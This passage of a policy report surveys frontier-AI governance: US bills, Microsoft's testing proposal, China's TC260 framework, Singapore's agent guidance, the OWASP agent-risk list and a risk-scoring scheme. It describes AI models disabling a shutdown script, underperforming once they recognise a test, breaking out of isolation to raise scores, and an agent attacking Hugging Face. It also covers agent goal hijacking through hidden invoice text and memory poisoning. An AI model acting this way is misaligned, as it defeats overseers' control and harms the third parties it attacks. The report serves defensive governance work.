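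Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued instead that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies would reduce the risks. His point about incentives is strong, because a company that spends an extra month on safety loses time to its rivals, while outsiders bear much of the harm if it doesn't. A voluntary promise can still have some legal force, because a company that misleads customers about keeping it may break consumer-protection law. California makes a similar argument in part of its case against OpenAI.

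### Four bills in Congress

By early December 2026 members of Congress had made three main proposals to regulate frontier AI, which the news outlet Transformer (2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. A fourth bill would ban superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. None of the four has become law.

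| Proposal | Risk it assumes | Control it adds |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (Representative Lori Trahan) | Some models will prove too dangerous, and the government may not know which. | Federal evaluations and the power to block a model, but no binding federal safety standards. |
| **MONITOR Act** (Senator Adam Schiff) | An advanced model could do serious harm once it is released. | Government approval before release. |
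| **SAFE AI Act** (a discussion draft with one Republican backer) | Danger can arise inside a company, from a model's unintended actions or from progress that is too fast. | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for unintended actions against third parties, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow. |
| **Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act** (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | No available safeguard can be trusted to control a superintelligent system. | A ban on such systems and on those with listed "precursor" traits, a pause in advanced development and a new federal department. |

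The MONITOR Act's approval rule is the easiest to understand, since regulators already approve drugs and aircraft before sale. But approval at release would not by itself have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during testing. The SAFE AI Act fits that case better because evaluators inside OpenAI might have seen the warning signs, and Hugging Face could have held the company liable without proving that OpenAI meant harm, depending on how Congress words the final rule.

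Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months. If progress continued at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic in October, about double the earlier rate, those 18 months would bring about as much progress as three years at the earlier rate. A shorter delay would mean less progress before the measures apply, but it would also give the new regulator less time to hire staff and write rules.

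A ban on superintelligence does not require deciding which safeguards are good enough, but it has to define what is forbidden. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the libertarian magazine Reason (2026), objects that the bill would cover existing systems. A narrower definition would avoid that but might apply only after a developer had trained a dangerous model. In November Casar made a narrower ban, on recursive self-improvement, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target a research activity rather than a level of ability, but officials would still have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them.

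### Microsoft's case for compulsory testing

In December 2026, Microsoft also called for binding rules. In *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026), it argues that private testing is not enough for some models because their abilities are too new and poorly understood. It wants companies to evaluate their own models, qualified third parties to assess them, and the government to test the most advanced ones before release. Outside scrutiny would increase with the risk.

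Under Microsoft's proposal, governments would respond to the results by setting graduated limits on autonomous AI research. People could still use AI as an assistant, but stronger safeguards would apply as systems worked more independently. Legislators would also give officials powers in advance to deal with other dangerous abilities. Officials could start by demanding information or more tests and, if the risk grew, restrict a developer's access to computing power or put an activity under stronger public control.

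Other proposals concern misuse and agents. Sellers of large amounts of computing power, or of access to high-risk abilities, would have to check who their customers are. Every agent would have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and permissions limited to its task. Controls outside the model would enforce these limits, as in the building-supplies wholesaler example. For high-stakes systems, Microsoft also wants a tested "safety brake" that can pause, isolate or shut down an agent from outside.

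Microsoft has a commercial interest in its proposals. Compulsory testing would most affect the developers of the strongest models, and its proposed rules for agents could increase demand for the kind of security products it sells. But Microsoft is also a major cloud provider, so the customer checks would apply to it too. The proposals would cover more of the harms seen in 2026 than a release test alone, because they also limit what an agent can do once it is running.

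### Cost, China and government expertise

Cost was already an objection to SB 53. According to a California Assembly analysis, the trade group TechNet opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The final law is fairly cheap to follow because its heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and a developer can put the required information in the system card or model card it already publishes.

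Compulsory testing would burden developers more, mainly by slowing releases. Testing for the minimum time that the EU's code suggests for most evaluations could delay each one by about a month. That may matter little if every competitor faces the same delay, but it could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals are abroad or outside the law's scope. Shutdown rules have a different problem, because developers cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. Supporters can limit the rules to models that the developer still controls, but that would leave open-weight models without this safeguard.

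The second objection is that strict rules would help China catch up. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how the federal government moved from an early concern with safety to actively opposing state regulation because it feared that too many rules would hold back development. Reuters reported in early November that Trump did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China.

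This objection is much stronger against some controls than others. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident hardly slows research, and protecting weights from theft helps preserve a lead. Limits on the pace of progress, or a national ban on superintelligence, would restrain American developers but not foreign ones. Supporters of these measures can reply that a lead is of little use if nobody can control the system that provides it, but this reply is strongest if other countries accept similar limits. Microsoft's proposal for compatible tests and joint preparation for severe cross-border incidents would be a first step in that direction.

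The third objection is that officials don't understand the models well enough to judge them. Trump made this point at the September meeting, saying the models were very complex and hard for outsiders to examine. The small size of the EU's evaluation unit lends this some support. Governments also struggle to match the salaries AI companies offer the same people.

Microsoft replies that governments can build on industry's existing tests and use its experts, as long as officials keep control of the requirements and the important decisions. Governments also have sensitive data that companies lack, which could help in judging whether a model's advice on weapons is dangerous. The arrangements that METR and other assessors reached with Anthropic and OpenAI in the autumn show that outsiders can work inside a developer. But a regulator that takes its tests and staff from the companies may also adopt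 their assumptions. Liability would reduce the need for official expertise, because a court can judge a harm after it has happened without knowing in advance which safeguard was right. However, it offers little protection against a catastrophe that no company could afford to compensate.

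## China's AI Safety Governance Framework

China has no comprehensive AI law, but a national standards committee has published an AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, treats agents as a separate source of risk and includes an appendix on managing them. Companies don't have to follow the framework, though regulators may judge them by it. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a nonprofit research institute, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have written another framework, which sets warning levels for frontier models similar to those Western developers use.

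### Who writes it and what force it has

The committee, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), lists the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre of the regulator, research institutes and companies among those that helped write version 3.0. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the yearly updates let the regulator keep its influence over AI by drawing on TC260's technical expertise.

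Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that the framework is voluntary but gives regulators a benchmark for supervising companies. He adds that companies can win users' trust by adopting it. A company that ignores the framework therefore breaks no law by doing so, but it may have to explain its decision to regulators.

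### From answering questions to carrying out tasks

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) focused on flaws in the technology and dangers in its use. A year later, version 2.0 added wider effects on society, such as lost jobs. It also introduced principles for grading risks (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in version 2.0 about the abuse of open-source models and loss of control of AI.

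TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) attributes the latest changes to a shift from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". Models have become better at planning long tasks, keeping track of long contexts and reasoning through complex problems, while agents have become better at using tools and working across applications. People without specialist skills can now use agents as office assistants or to operate a phone. TC260 expects this to lead to automated cyberattacks that upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and to failures in computer systems that spread to the physical world. Wen gives the second reason for listing agents and robots separately in 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

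In the framework, TC260 calls innovation the first priority and recommends regulatory sandboxes, controlled settings in which companies can try new technology and correct their mistakes. It also says AI should remain under human control at all times, and calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

### Three classes of risk

TC260 sorts risks by where they come from.

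| Class | Source | Entries that matter most for general-purpose models and agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Inherent** | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing equipment | Invented answers, weak safety training, malicious instructions in the input, poisoned data, and models that deceive testers or disobey users |
| **Application** | Mistakes, misuse and attacks when people put AI to work | Agents with excessive permissions, robots that injure people, and cyberattacks by or with the help of AI |
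| **Derivative** | Effects on society and the wider world | Disruption of social structures, the environment, culture and ethics, and AI that escapes human control |

TC260's class of inherent risks covers closed models as well as open ones. TC260 objects that a closed model's developer designs the safety mechanisms alone, under rules that outsiders can hardly audit and users cannot adjust. With an open model, users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy. Developers therefore need to give outsiders access to closed models and address the risks of open models before release.

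TC260 also counts foreign export controls among the inherent risks, because they can cut off supplies of chips, software and services. This is more a risk to China's AI industry than a risk from AI, and the Western company frameworks have no equivalent. In October, AsiaOne reported that China had proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies.

TC260 classifies loss of human control as a derivative risk, but lists the behaviour that could lead to it under inherent risks. A text box describes models that disabled a shutdown script to continue a task, deliberately did worse after recognising a test, or broke out of their isolation and into real outside systems to improve their test scores. The box names no developer, but the last example closely resembles the break-ins of 2026. Autonomous attacks appear again under application risks, where an agent with a legitimate task breaks its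 rules and attacks another system to complete it.

One break-in can therefore fall into all three classes. The overlap helps when each problem goes to the people who can fix it, since the model's developer can change the training that made the model reckless and the organisation running the test can cut off the test's internet access. But each could also avoid responsibility by saying the problem belongs in the other's class.

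The preface describes self-improving AI as a longer-term concern. TC260 believes AI already shows signs of speeding up its own development, and warns that the pace and direction of progress may exceed what people can foresee or control. The preface sets no figure for when this becomes dangerous, whereas Anthropic's policy specifies a doubling of progress and OpenAI's specifies a fivefold speed-up.

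### Grading one agent

In Appendix 1 of the framework, TC260 sets out principles for grading risks. The grade depends on the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's level of intelligence, and the scale of use. The people responsible then match their safeguards to the grade.

The building-supplies wholesaler's model illustrates how these factors interact. As a chatbot that answered questions about invoices, it worked in a low-stakes setting, could not act, and served a few clerks. Once it became an agent that pays suppliers, the setting was riskier and the system could plan and act by itself, but the scale hardly changed because one firm used it and it could pay out at most €500 a day.

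Now suppose a software company sells the same agent, with the same cap, to 100,000 firms. A single flaw could then misdirect up to €50 million a day, so the grade should rise even though the model and its permissions are the same for each firm. A threshold for training compute would treat the chatbot, the single agent and the 100,000 agents alike.

A system can also rate high on one of the three dimensions and low on another. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was highly capable, but OpenAI used it only in research. If an assessor averaged the dimensions, the prototype would get a lower grade because it had few users. An assessor would do better to grade a system that can break into other computers by its most dangerous dimension.

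A grade also depends on good tests. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the regulator's technical centre, acknowledges in the same report that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Until those tests exist, third parties have few ways to verify a company's claims.

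### Risks and controls for agents

Appendix 2 is a risk management framework for agents, and TC260 gives it about three times as many pages as the grading principles. Singapore has gone further and written a whole framework for organisations that deploy agents. In its classification of risks, TC260 names four ways in which an agent can fail:

- *Identity and permissions.* Someone steals the agent's credentials or impersonates it, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
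- *Reasoning and planning.* The agent misunderstands the request or drifts from it, or an attacker replaces its goal.
- *Tool use.* An attacker takes over a tool or feeds false data into its replies, or the agent overloads a service.
- *Memory.* The agent keeps information it should have deleted, remembers it wrongly, or stores something that an attacker planted.

The white text in the wholesaler's invoice would exploit the second weakness. If the agent then saved the fraudster's account number as the supplier's, the fourth weakness would let the same trick affect later payments.

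A separate Chinese guide sets out controls for these weaknesses. Xinhuanet, the website of the state news agency Xinhua, published it in June 2026 with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and other organisations. The guide covers an agent's operation from the input it receives to its work with other agents, according to *《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (曹 and 向, 2026).

| Stage | Main controls in the June guide |
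|---|---|
| **Input** | Defend against hidden instructions and against images or sounds designed to mislead the model. |
| **Memory** | Keep sessions apart, encrypt what the agent stores and prevent tampering. |
| **Tools** | Route requests through a gateway and grant only the permissions the task needs. |
| **Execution** | Run actions in a sandbox and have a person review dangerous ones. |
| **Work with other agents** | Verify each agent's identity and monitor how the group behaves. |

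The guide also has five levels, but they rate the strength of an agent's protection rather than the danger it poses. An agent at level 1 meets basic compliance requirements, and level 2 adds stronger controls and audits. Level 3 adds protection against fairly serious threats throughout the agent's life. Level 4 extends this to agents that work together across systems and organisations, and level 5 adds layered defences against skilled, persistent attackers. Assessors review documents, check configurations and try to break in.

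A buyer chooses a level to suit the intended use. The wholesaler would probably want level 3 for an agent that makes payments, and level 4 if a supplier's agent started sending it invoices. The guide's rule for financial services would require a person to review every operation involving money. The wholesaler's clerks now confirm each account only once, and the agent then pays without asking. Reviewing every payment would stop more fraud, but it would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

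Part of the guide serves the interests of its publisher, Xinhua. The guide recommends that assistants draw on authoritative sources to avoid false or unacceptable content, and Xinhua offers its own news archive as one. For government use, the guide also calls for ideological safety checks. Neither measure would do much to stop an agent from misusing its permissions.

TC260 divides responsibility among model developers, service providers and users. Its safety guidelines have separate parts for developing a model, building and deploying an application, running it, and using it. In the wholesaler's example, the developer would be responsible for how well the model resists hidden instructions, the wholesaler for the permissions it grants and for monitoring the agent, and the clerks for using it properly. 央视新闻 reports that companies should build safety into every step from design to retirement,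 while government departments improve rules, standards and monitoring. Industry bodies can share warnings about incidents, which could help the next firm that receives the same fraudulent invoice.

### Where Chinese law goes further and where it stops

China's binding rules for generative AI deal mainly with services and content that reach the public. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a safety assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. These labels help people recognise fakes, but harmful actions by AI agents, such as diverting a payment, may produce no content to label.

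Other measures are weaker or more general. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services, but it is a recommended standard, as the "GB/T" in its number indicates. A new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law, noted by the newsletter AI Safety in China, commits the state to supporting research and strengthening risk monitoring but sets no thresholds for developers.

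For agents, the government has mostly issued policy and technical standards. Its May 2026 opinions, which Sinocism published in translation, define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously. The following month, China released seven national standards for connecting agents. According to *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* (Li, 2026), they cover how agents identify themselves, find one another, work together and call outside tools. *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) compares the common identity system to an identity card. The system could help investigators trace an action to an agent, but identifying an agent does not determine what it may do.

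None of the binding rules described here requires companies to grade agents as TC260 recommends, follow Appendix 2, or stop training when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. The interim measures also exempt companies and researchers who do not offer their systems to the public. They would therefore not cover a test like the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face, although China's ordinary laws against hacking would cover the break-in itself. California's law, by contrast, requires large developers to follow their frameworks but lets them decide what the frameworks contain.

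AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of news reports from November, describes Chinese officials' plans for standards covering development through deployment and for legislation on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. The reports give no timetable.

### Shanghai's yellow and red lines

TC260's grading suits a wide range of products. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI released the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which concerns catastrophic risks from general-purpose models. They offered it as an example for other developers, so it too is voluntary.

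The framework divides risks into green, yellow and red zones. Under the framework, a red line marks an unacceptable risk, and a yellow line below it gives an early warning. The idea comes from *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to capability and safety rising together, like a 45-degree line on a graph. The paper proposes yellow lines as a complement to policies such as Anthropic's. A model below the yellow line needs only basic testing, while one above it needs stricter safety measures and stronger assurance.

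According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), a developer whose model approaches a yellow line should add protections and oversight before going ahead. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on further development or public release. Yellow lines thus function much like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Red lines can restrict development as well as release, whereas Google DeepMind's critical levels restrict development only if the model's weights are not secure enough.

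One red line for biology is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework pairs it with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which tests skills used in biology research. Neither benchmark involves novices working with a model, so they cover only part of what the red line describes, as with the Frontier Model Forum's threshold.

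Shanghai AI Laboratory published its first results the same month, in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). It tested frontier models in seven risk areas. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. Three months earlier, OpenAI had stopped testing its models for this risk before release. The result suggests that the ability was measurable enough to track, though it doesn't show that the models could manipulate an election.

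The laboratory acknowledged that limits in its methods might have affected the results, which are also well out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google DeepMind's own alert threshold for cyberattacks the same year, so the green result for cyber offence may partly reflect where the laboratory set its threshold.

Concordia AI, which independently evaluates models through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, has published more recent findings in *AI Safety in China*. In May 2026, it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In its August update, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. These results come from a separate monitoring project, so they do not by themselves show that any model has crossed one of the red lines.

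If a model crosses a red line only after its developer has published the weights, it is too late to withhold them. This matters especially in China, where developers publish the weights of many of their strongest models. In November 2026, Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, published Tse, Galeev and colleagues' *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), which is specifically for open-weight releases. Z.AI had already tried a staged release in September, with GLM-5.3. Releasing a model in stages gives the developer time to find a dangerous ability while it can still withhold the weights.

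## Singapore's framework for organisations that deploy agents

A company that buys access to a model has little control over its capabilities, but it decides what an agent built on the model is allowed to do. Singapore published a framework for these decisions in January 2026 and expanded it in May. The framework is guidance rather than law, and it covers limits set in advance, human accountability, technical controls and duties towards users. A month before the first version, OWASP, an open community of security specialists, published a list of the main security risks of agents. During 2026, researchers also proposed a way to score an agent's risk and analysed what changes when agents from different organisations interact.

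### The OWASP list of agent risks

The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025. A member of the list's review board explains the entries and their remedies in Resilient Cyber's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*.

| Entry | Risk | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent goal hijack** | Hidden or misleading text gives the agent an attacker's goal. | Treat all text as untrusted, and check intent before high-impact actions. |
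| **Tool misuse and exploitation** | The agent uses a permitted tool harmfully, for example to delete valid records. | Give each tool the fewest permissions it needs, and require approval for risky actions. |
| **Identity and privilege abuse** | The agent inherits or borrows more authority than its task needs. | Grant permissions for one task and a limited time. |
| **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities** | An outside tool, model or plug-in contains something malicious. | Verify where it came from, fix the version and isolate it. |
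| **Unexpected code execution** | The agent writes or runs harmful code. | Run code in a sandbox, away from live systems. |
| **Memory and context poisoning** | An attacker plants false information that the agent uses later. | Check what enters the memory, and keep users' sessions apart. |
| **Insecure inter-agent communication** | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents. | Sign messages and verify the sender. |
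| **Cascading failures** | One error spreads through connected agents. | Isolate agents from one another, and check outputs before passing them on. |
| **Human-agent trust exploitation** | A person approves something harmful because the agent sounds convincing. | Ask for explicit confirmation, and keep logs that nobody can alter. |
| **Rogue agents** | The agent departs from its purpose and acts harmfully or deceptively. | Monitor its behaviour, confine it and be ready to shut it down. |

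Several of these can occur in one incident. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then tells a finance employee that a supplier's payment is safe because it meets company policy, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The four weaknesses in China's framework all lie in the agent and its connections, whereas OWASP also includes the person who approves the action.

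OWASP (2025) reports that its *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* took more than a year and drew on over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. The review board included people from the European Commission, the Alan Turing Institute and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) maintain that none of the risks is theoretical, but they name a specific incident or demonstrated attack for only six of the ten, such as the deletion of a live database by an agent from the software company Replit. They name none for identity abuse, insecure communication, cascading failures or misplaced trust. The list works well as a checklist, but it doesn't show how often each problem occurs. Some contributors work for companies that sell protection against these risks.

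### Limits set in advance

Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) presented the first version of its framework at Davos on 22 January. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) called it the world's first comprehensive guide for companies that deploy agents. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that wrote the framework, then revised it using feedback from more than 60 companies. Version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that build their own agents and those that buy them.

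IMDA distinguishes an agent's action-space, which is what it can reach and change, from its autonomy. An agent that can search any file without asking but cannot edit any has a small action-space and a lot of autonomy. An agent that can edit files and browse the web but needs approval for each step has a larger action-space and less autonomy. Permissions limit the action-space, while fixed procedures and approvals limit autonomy.

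Before deploying an agent, an organisation should estimate how likely it is to go wrong and how much harm would follow. The possible harm is greater if the agent can access sensitive data, change records or take irreversible actions. Errors are more likely when the agent has complex tasks or more autonomy. Access to outside systems increases both the likelihood of errors and the possible harm, because the agent can leak data to those systems and pick up hidden instructions from them.

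The organisation should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs, have it follow a set procedure where one exists, and prepare a way to take it offline. IMDA prefers limits that software enforces, such as the building-supplies wholesaler's cap on payments, over limits written in a prompt.

Dayos, a company that automates office work, used this approach when it replaced its system for internal IT requests with an agent. It first scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

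- *About 60% of requests*, such as password resets, go to the agent alone. It proposes a solution, the employee who asked confirms it, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- *About 30%*, such as failed connections between programs, go to the agent for diagnosis, but an engineer must approve the fix.
- *The remaining 10%*, such as security changes, go to people.

Dayos retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. The case study gives no error rate, and it treats every action in the first group as reversible. A password reset is reversible if the account's owner asked for it. If an impostor asked, staff can reset the password again, but they cannot take back what the impostor has read, and an audit two weeks later would be too late to prevent that.

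### Human accountability and why approval can fail

IMDA's second area covers who is responsible for the agent's actions. In its model, senior managers decide what agents may be used for, product teams build and test them, security teams look for weaknesses, and users follow the rules and report problems. If an outside company supplies the agent, the contract should specify who is responsible for security and data. A buyer that cannot get proper logs or access controls from the supplier should limit the data the agent can access or choose another product.

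An agent should need a person's approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for that agent. Users can add their own rules, such as a spending limit. But IMDA warns that approval can become a formality because of automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially when it has worked well before. A clerk who has approved 500 correct payments in a row, for example, has little reason to look closely at the next one, so a better agent can get a less careful review. Too many approval requests also tire reviewers.

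IMDA suggests measuring this by the override rate, which is how often people reject or change what the agent proposes. A very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them wrong, and the reviewer correctly rejects 4. The other 16 errors get through, and the override rate is 0.4%. The rate would also be 0.4% if the agent had made only 4 errors and the reviewer had caught them all.

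The rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewer is careless or the agent is reliable. IMDA also recommends tracking how quickly reviewers respond and looking for those whose decisions differ from everyone else's. An organisation could test reviewers more directly by planting requests it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch.

IMDA recommends that approval requests contain a short description with the risk made clear, rather than pages of logs. For high-risk actions, it also recommends that the reviewer give a written justification. Reviewers need to know the subject well enough to spot a mistake. They should also know that an agent's written reasoning may not be the real basis for its action. If nobody is available to approve an action, the system should block it.

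The Chinese technology company Tencent tried to limit the number of approval requests in CodeBuddy, a coding agent that its engineers use. By default, CodeBuddy can read files without approval but needs it to edit files, fetch something from the network or run a command. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval for a command can be permanent within a project. Engineers can loosen these settings for a prototype or tighten them for a project that has access to passwords or live systems.

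Permanent approval saves time, but an attacker can exploit it by attaching a harmful instruction to a familiar command. CodeBuddy therefore monitors for suspicious commands and requests approval again even if an engineer has approved a similar one before. It also explains complicated commands in plain language. This helps engineers who can't read the commands, but if the agent writes the explanation, a hijacked agent could write a reassuring one. The case study doesn't report how often engineers reject requests or how many harmful commands the monitor catches.

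### Technical controls, tests and gradual rollout

The controls in IMDA's third area work even when no one is watching the agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources sets which records the agent may use and the maximum total it may transfer. Secure hardware does the calculations and blocks anything outside those limits. The agent sees only reference numbers, so an attacker who hijacks it cannot make it reveal salaries or bank details. Fixed rules like these suit payments. For harms that are hard to define in advance, such as abusive language, IMDA accepts that an AI filter may work better.

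Before deployment, testers should check whether the agent completes its task, follows company policy, calls the right tools with the right inputs and copes with errors. They should examine the agent's steps as well as the final result. They also need to repeat each test, because an agent may act differently each time. If an agent does something harmful in 1 run out of 200, then 20 test runs have about a 90% chance of missing it. About 600 runs would reduce that chance to 5%.

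Tests should resemble real use, but IMDA warns against giving an agent real tools too early. The break-ins of 2026 show how serious the consequences can be. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, as a person would, and kept people involved throughout. One task was to help citizens apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details the application did not need. According to its logged reasoning, it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to include everything it had received. In another test, a malicious chatbot told the agent to visit arbitrary web addresses, and in some instances it did. A list of permitted websites would have blocked those visits.

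IMDA then recommends a gradual rollout, starting with trained users, approved tools or low-risk systems. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, applied all three limits. In October 2025 it gave two coding agents, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot, to its own developers, and added Claude Code in April 2026. At first, the agents could work only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and held less sensitive data. They could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for such connections.

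GovTech found that constant approval requests put a heavy load on developers, and it now lets them run agents in a sandbox, where the agents can run some commands without asking. Its first procedure for connecting outside tools was also cumbersome, so GovTech simplified it before offering it more widely. In May 2026 it was beginning to extend the agents to other government agencies, with outside contractors to follow. This experience suggests that good containment can replace some approvals, although the case study has no figures on errors or attacks in either phase.

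After deployment, the organisation should log what the agent does and decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one should stop the agent until a person has looked at it. IMDA also asks organisations to define which changes call for a new review. A small edit to a prompt may need only a light check, but a new model or more autonomy may need a full one. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment at once.

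### Duties towards users

Organisations should tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an agent. Customers should also know what the agent can do, how it uses their data and which person to contact if something goes wrong. The software company Workday, for example, gives users a factsheet for its recruiting agent. The agent can compare candidates with the requirements of a job, but it cannot decide whom to hire.

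Employees who use agents in their own work also need training in how agents fail. IMDA adds that they should keep practising the skills the agent replaces, because new staff often learn a job through the simple tasks that agents now do. If the wholesaler's payment agent broke down after two years, the firm would still need someone who could process invoices by hand.

IMDA also suggests organisations might ask users to check everything an agent tells them. Automation bias makes this a weak safeguard, since customers are even less likely than trained staff to check every answer.

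### Scoring an IT-support agent

IMDA lists risk factors but does not say how to combine them. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a formula in which an assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions. The agent is high-risk if any score is 3, or if it is fully autonomous and a human only observes. Otherwise, it is medium-risk if its highest score is 2 and low-risk if every score is 1.

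A hypothetical IT-support agent at a company with 2,000 employees can reset any employee's password and change settings in office software without asking, though IT staff can watch it and step in.

| Dimension | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Autonomy** | 2 | It acts alone, but staff can intervene. |
| **Decision scope** | 2 | It makes decisions for the IT help desk. |
| **Temporal coupling** | 1 | It handles each request separately. |
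| **Action authority** | 2 | It can change accounts and settings. |
| **System reach** | 2 | It uses several internal systems. |
| **Blast radius** | 3 | A fault could affect the whole company. |
| **Persistence** | 2 | It keeps its memory for one session. |
| **Reversibility** | 2 | Staff can undo a reset, but not everything an impostor does with it. |
| **Control authority** | 1 | It supervises no other agents. |
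| **Data sensitivity** | 2 | It reads internal requests. |
| **Aggregation risk** | 1 | It does not combine data from different requests. |
| **Data egress paths** | 1 | It can reply only within the help-desk system. |

The total is 21 and the average is 1.75, but the score of 3 for blast radius makes the agent high-risk. ARC's controls for that tier are heavy for a help-desk agent. They include validation by an outside party, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and the board may have to approve the agent.

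The company could instead restrict the agent to one department of 100 people and exclude administrators' accounts. The blast radius then falls to 2 and the agent becomes medium-risk. ARC's controls for this tier include limits on behaviour, a kill switch and enhanced monitoring. The company could cap the number of resets per hour, give staff a button that cancels the agent's credentials, and send an alert whenever resets suddenly increase.

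If the company likes the result, it may deploy 20 such agents, one for each department. ARC gives a group of agents the tier of its highest-risk member, so the group is still medium-risk. An attacker who hijacks one agent can now reach only 100 people. But all 20 agents run on the same model, and a flaw in it could still affect the whole company.

The average score has no effect on the tier. Liu and colleagues say it helps separate low risk from medium, but the low tier requires all 1s, so any agent in it averages 1. Apart from the separate rule on autonomy, the highest score determines the tier, so an agent with one 3 and eleven 1s gets the same tier as an agent with twelve 3s.

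One disputed score can therefore change the outcome. Another assessor might give the restricted IT agent a 3 for reversibility, because data that an impostor has copied can't be taken back, and that score would make the agent high-risk again. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that scoring is subjective. In one of their own examples, they give an agent that makes purchases and payments a 1 for action authority, the score for agents that only read or advise. Their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to carry out transactions. A 3 would move the agent from medium risk to high.

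They present their scores as illustrations and report no study that validates them. A study could have several assessors score the same agents independently and measure how often they agree, or follow agents after deployment to see whether those in the high tier cause more incidents. Without such studies, the tiers don't show how likely an agent is to cause harm. They are useful mainly for getting a company to consider each dimension and see which design change would reduce the risk.

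### When agents of different organisations meet

ARC and most of IMDA's advice assume that one organisation controls the agent and its surroundings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, examines what happens when that isn't true. It distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the agents share.

- *Singular governance.* One organisation governs every agent. The wholesaler runs one agent that reads invoices and another that pays them, so it can test them together and switch both off.
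- *Federated governance.* Several organisations deploy agents in a shared setting under agreed rules. The wholesaler's agent and a supplier's agent meet on a trading platform. The wholesaler can inspect only its own agent, and the supplier may gain if the other agent pays too much.
- *Open environments.* No central authority governs the agents. The wholesaler's agent searches the internet for new suppliers and deals with agents whose owners may be unknown.

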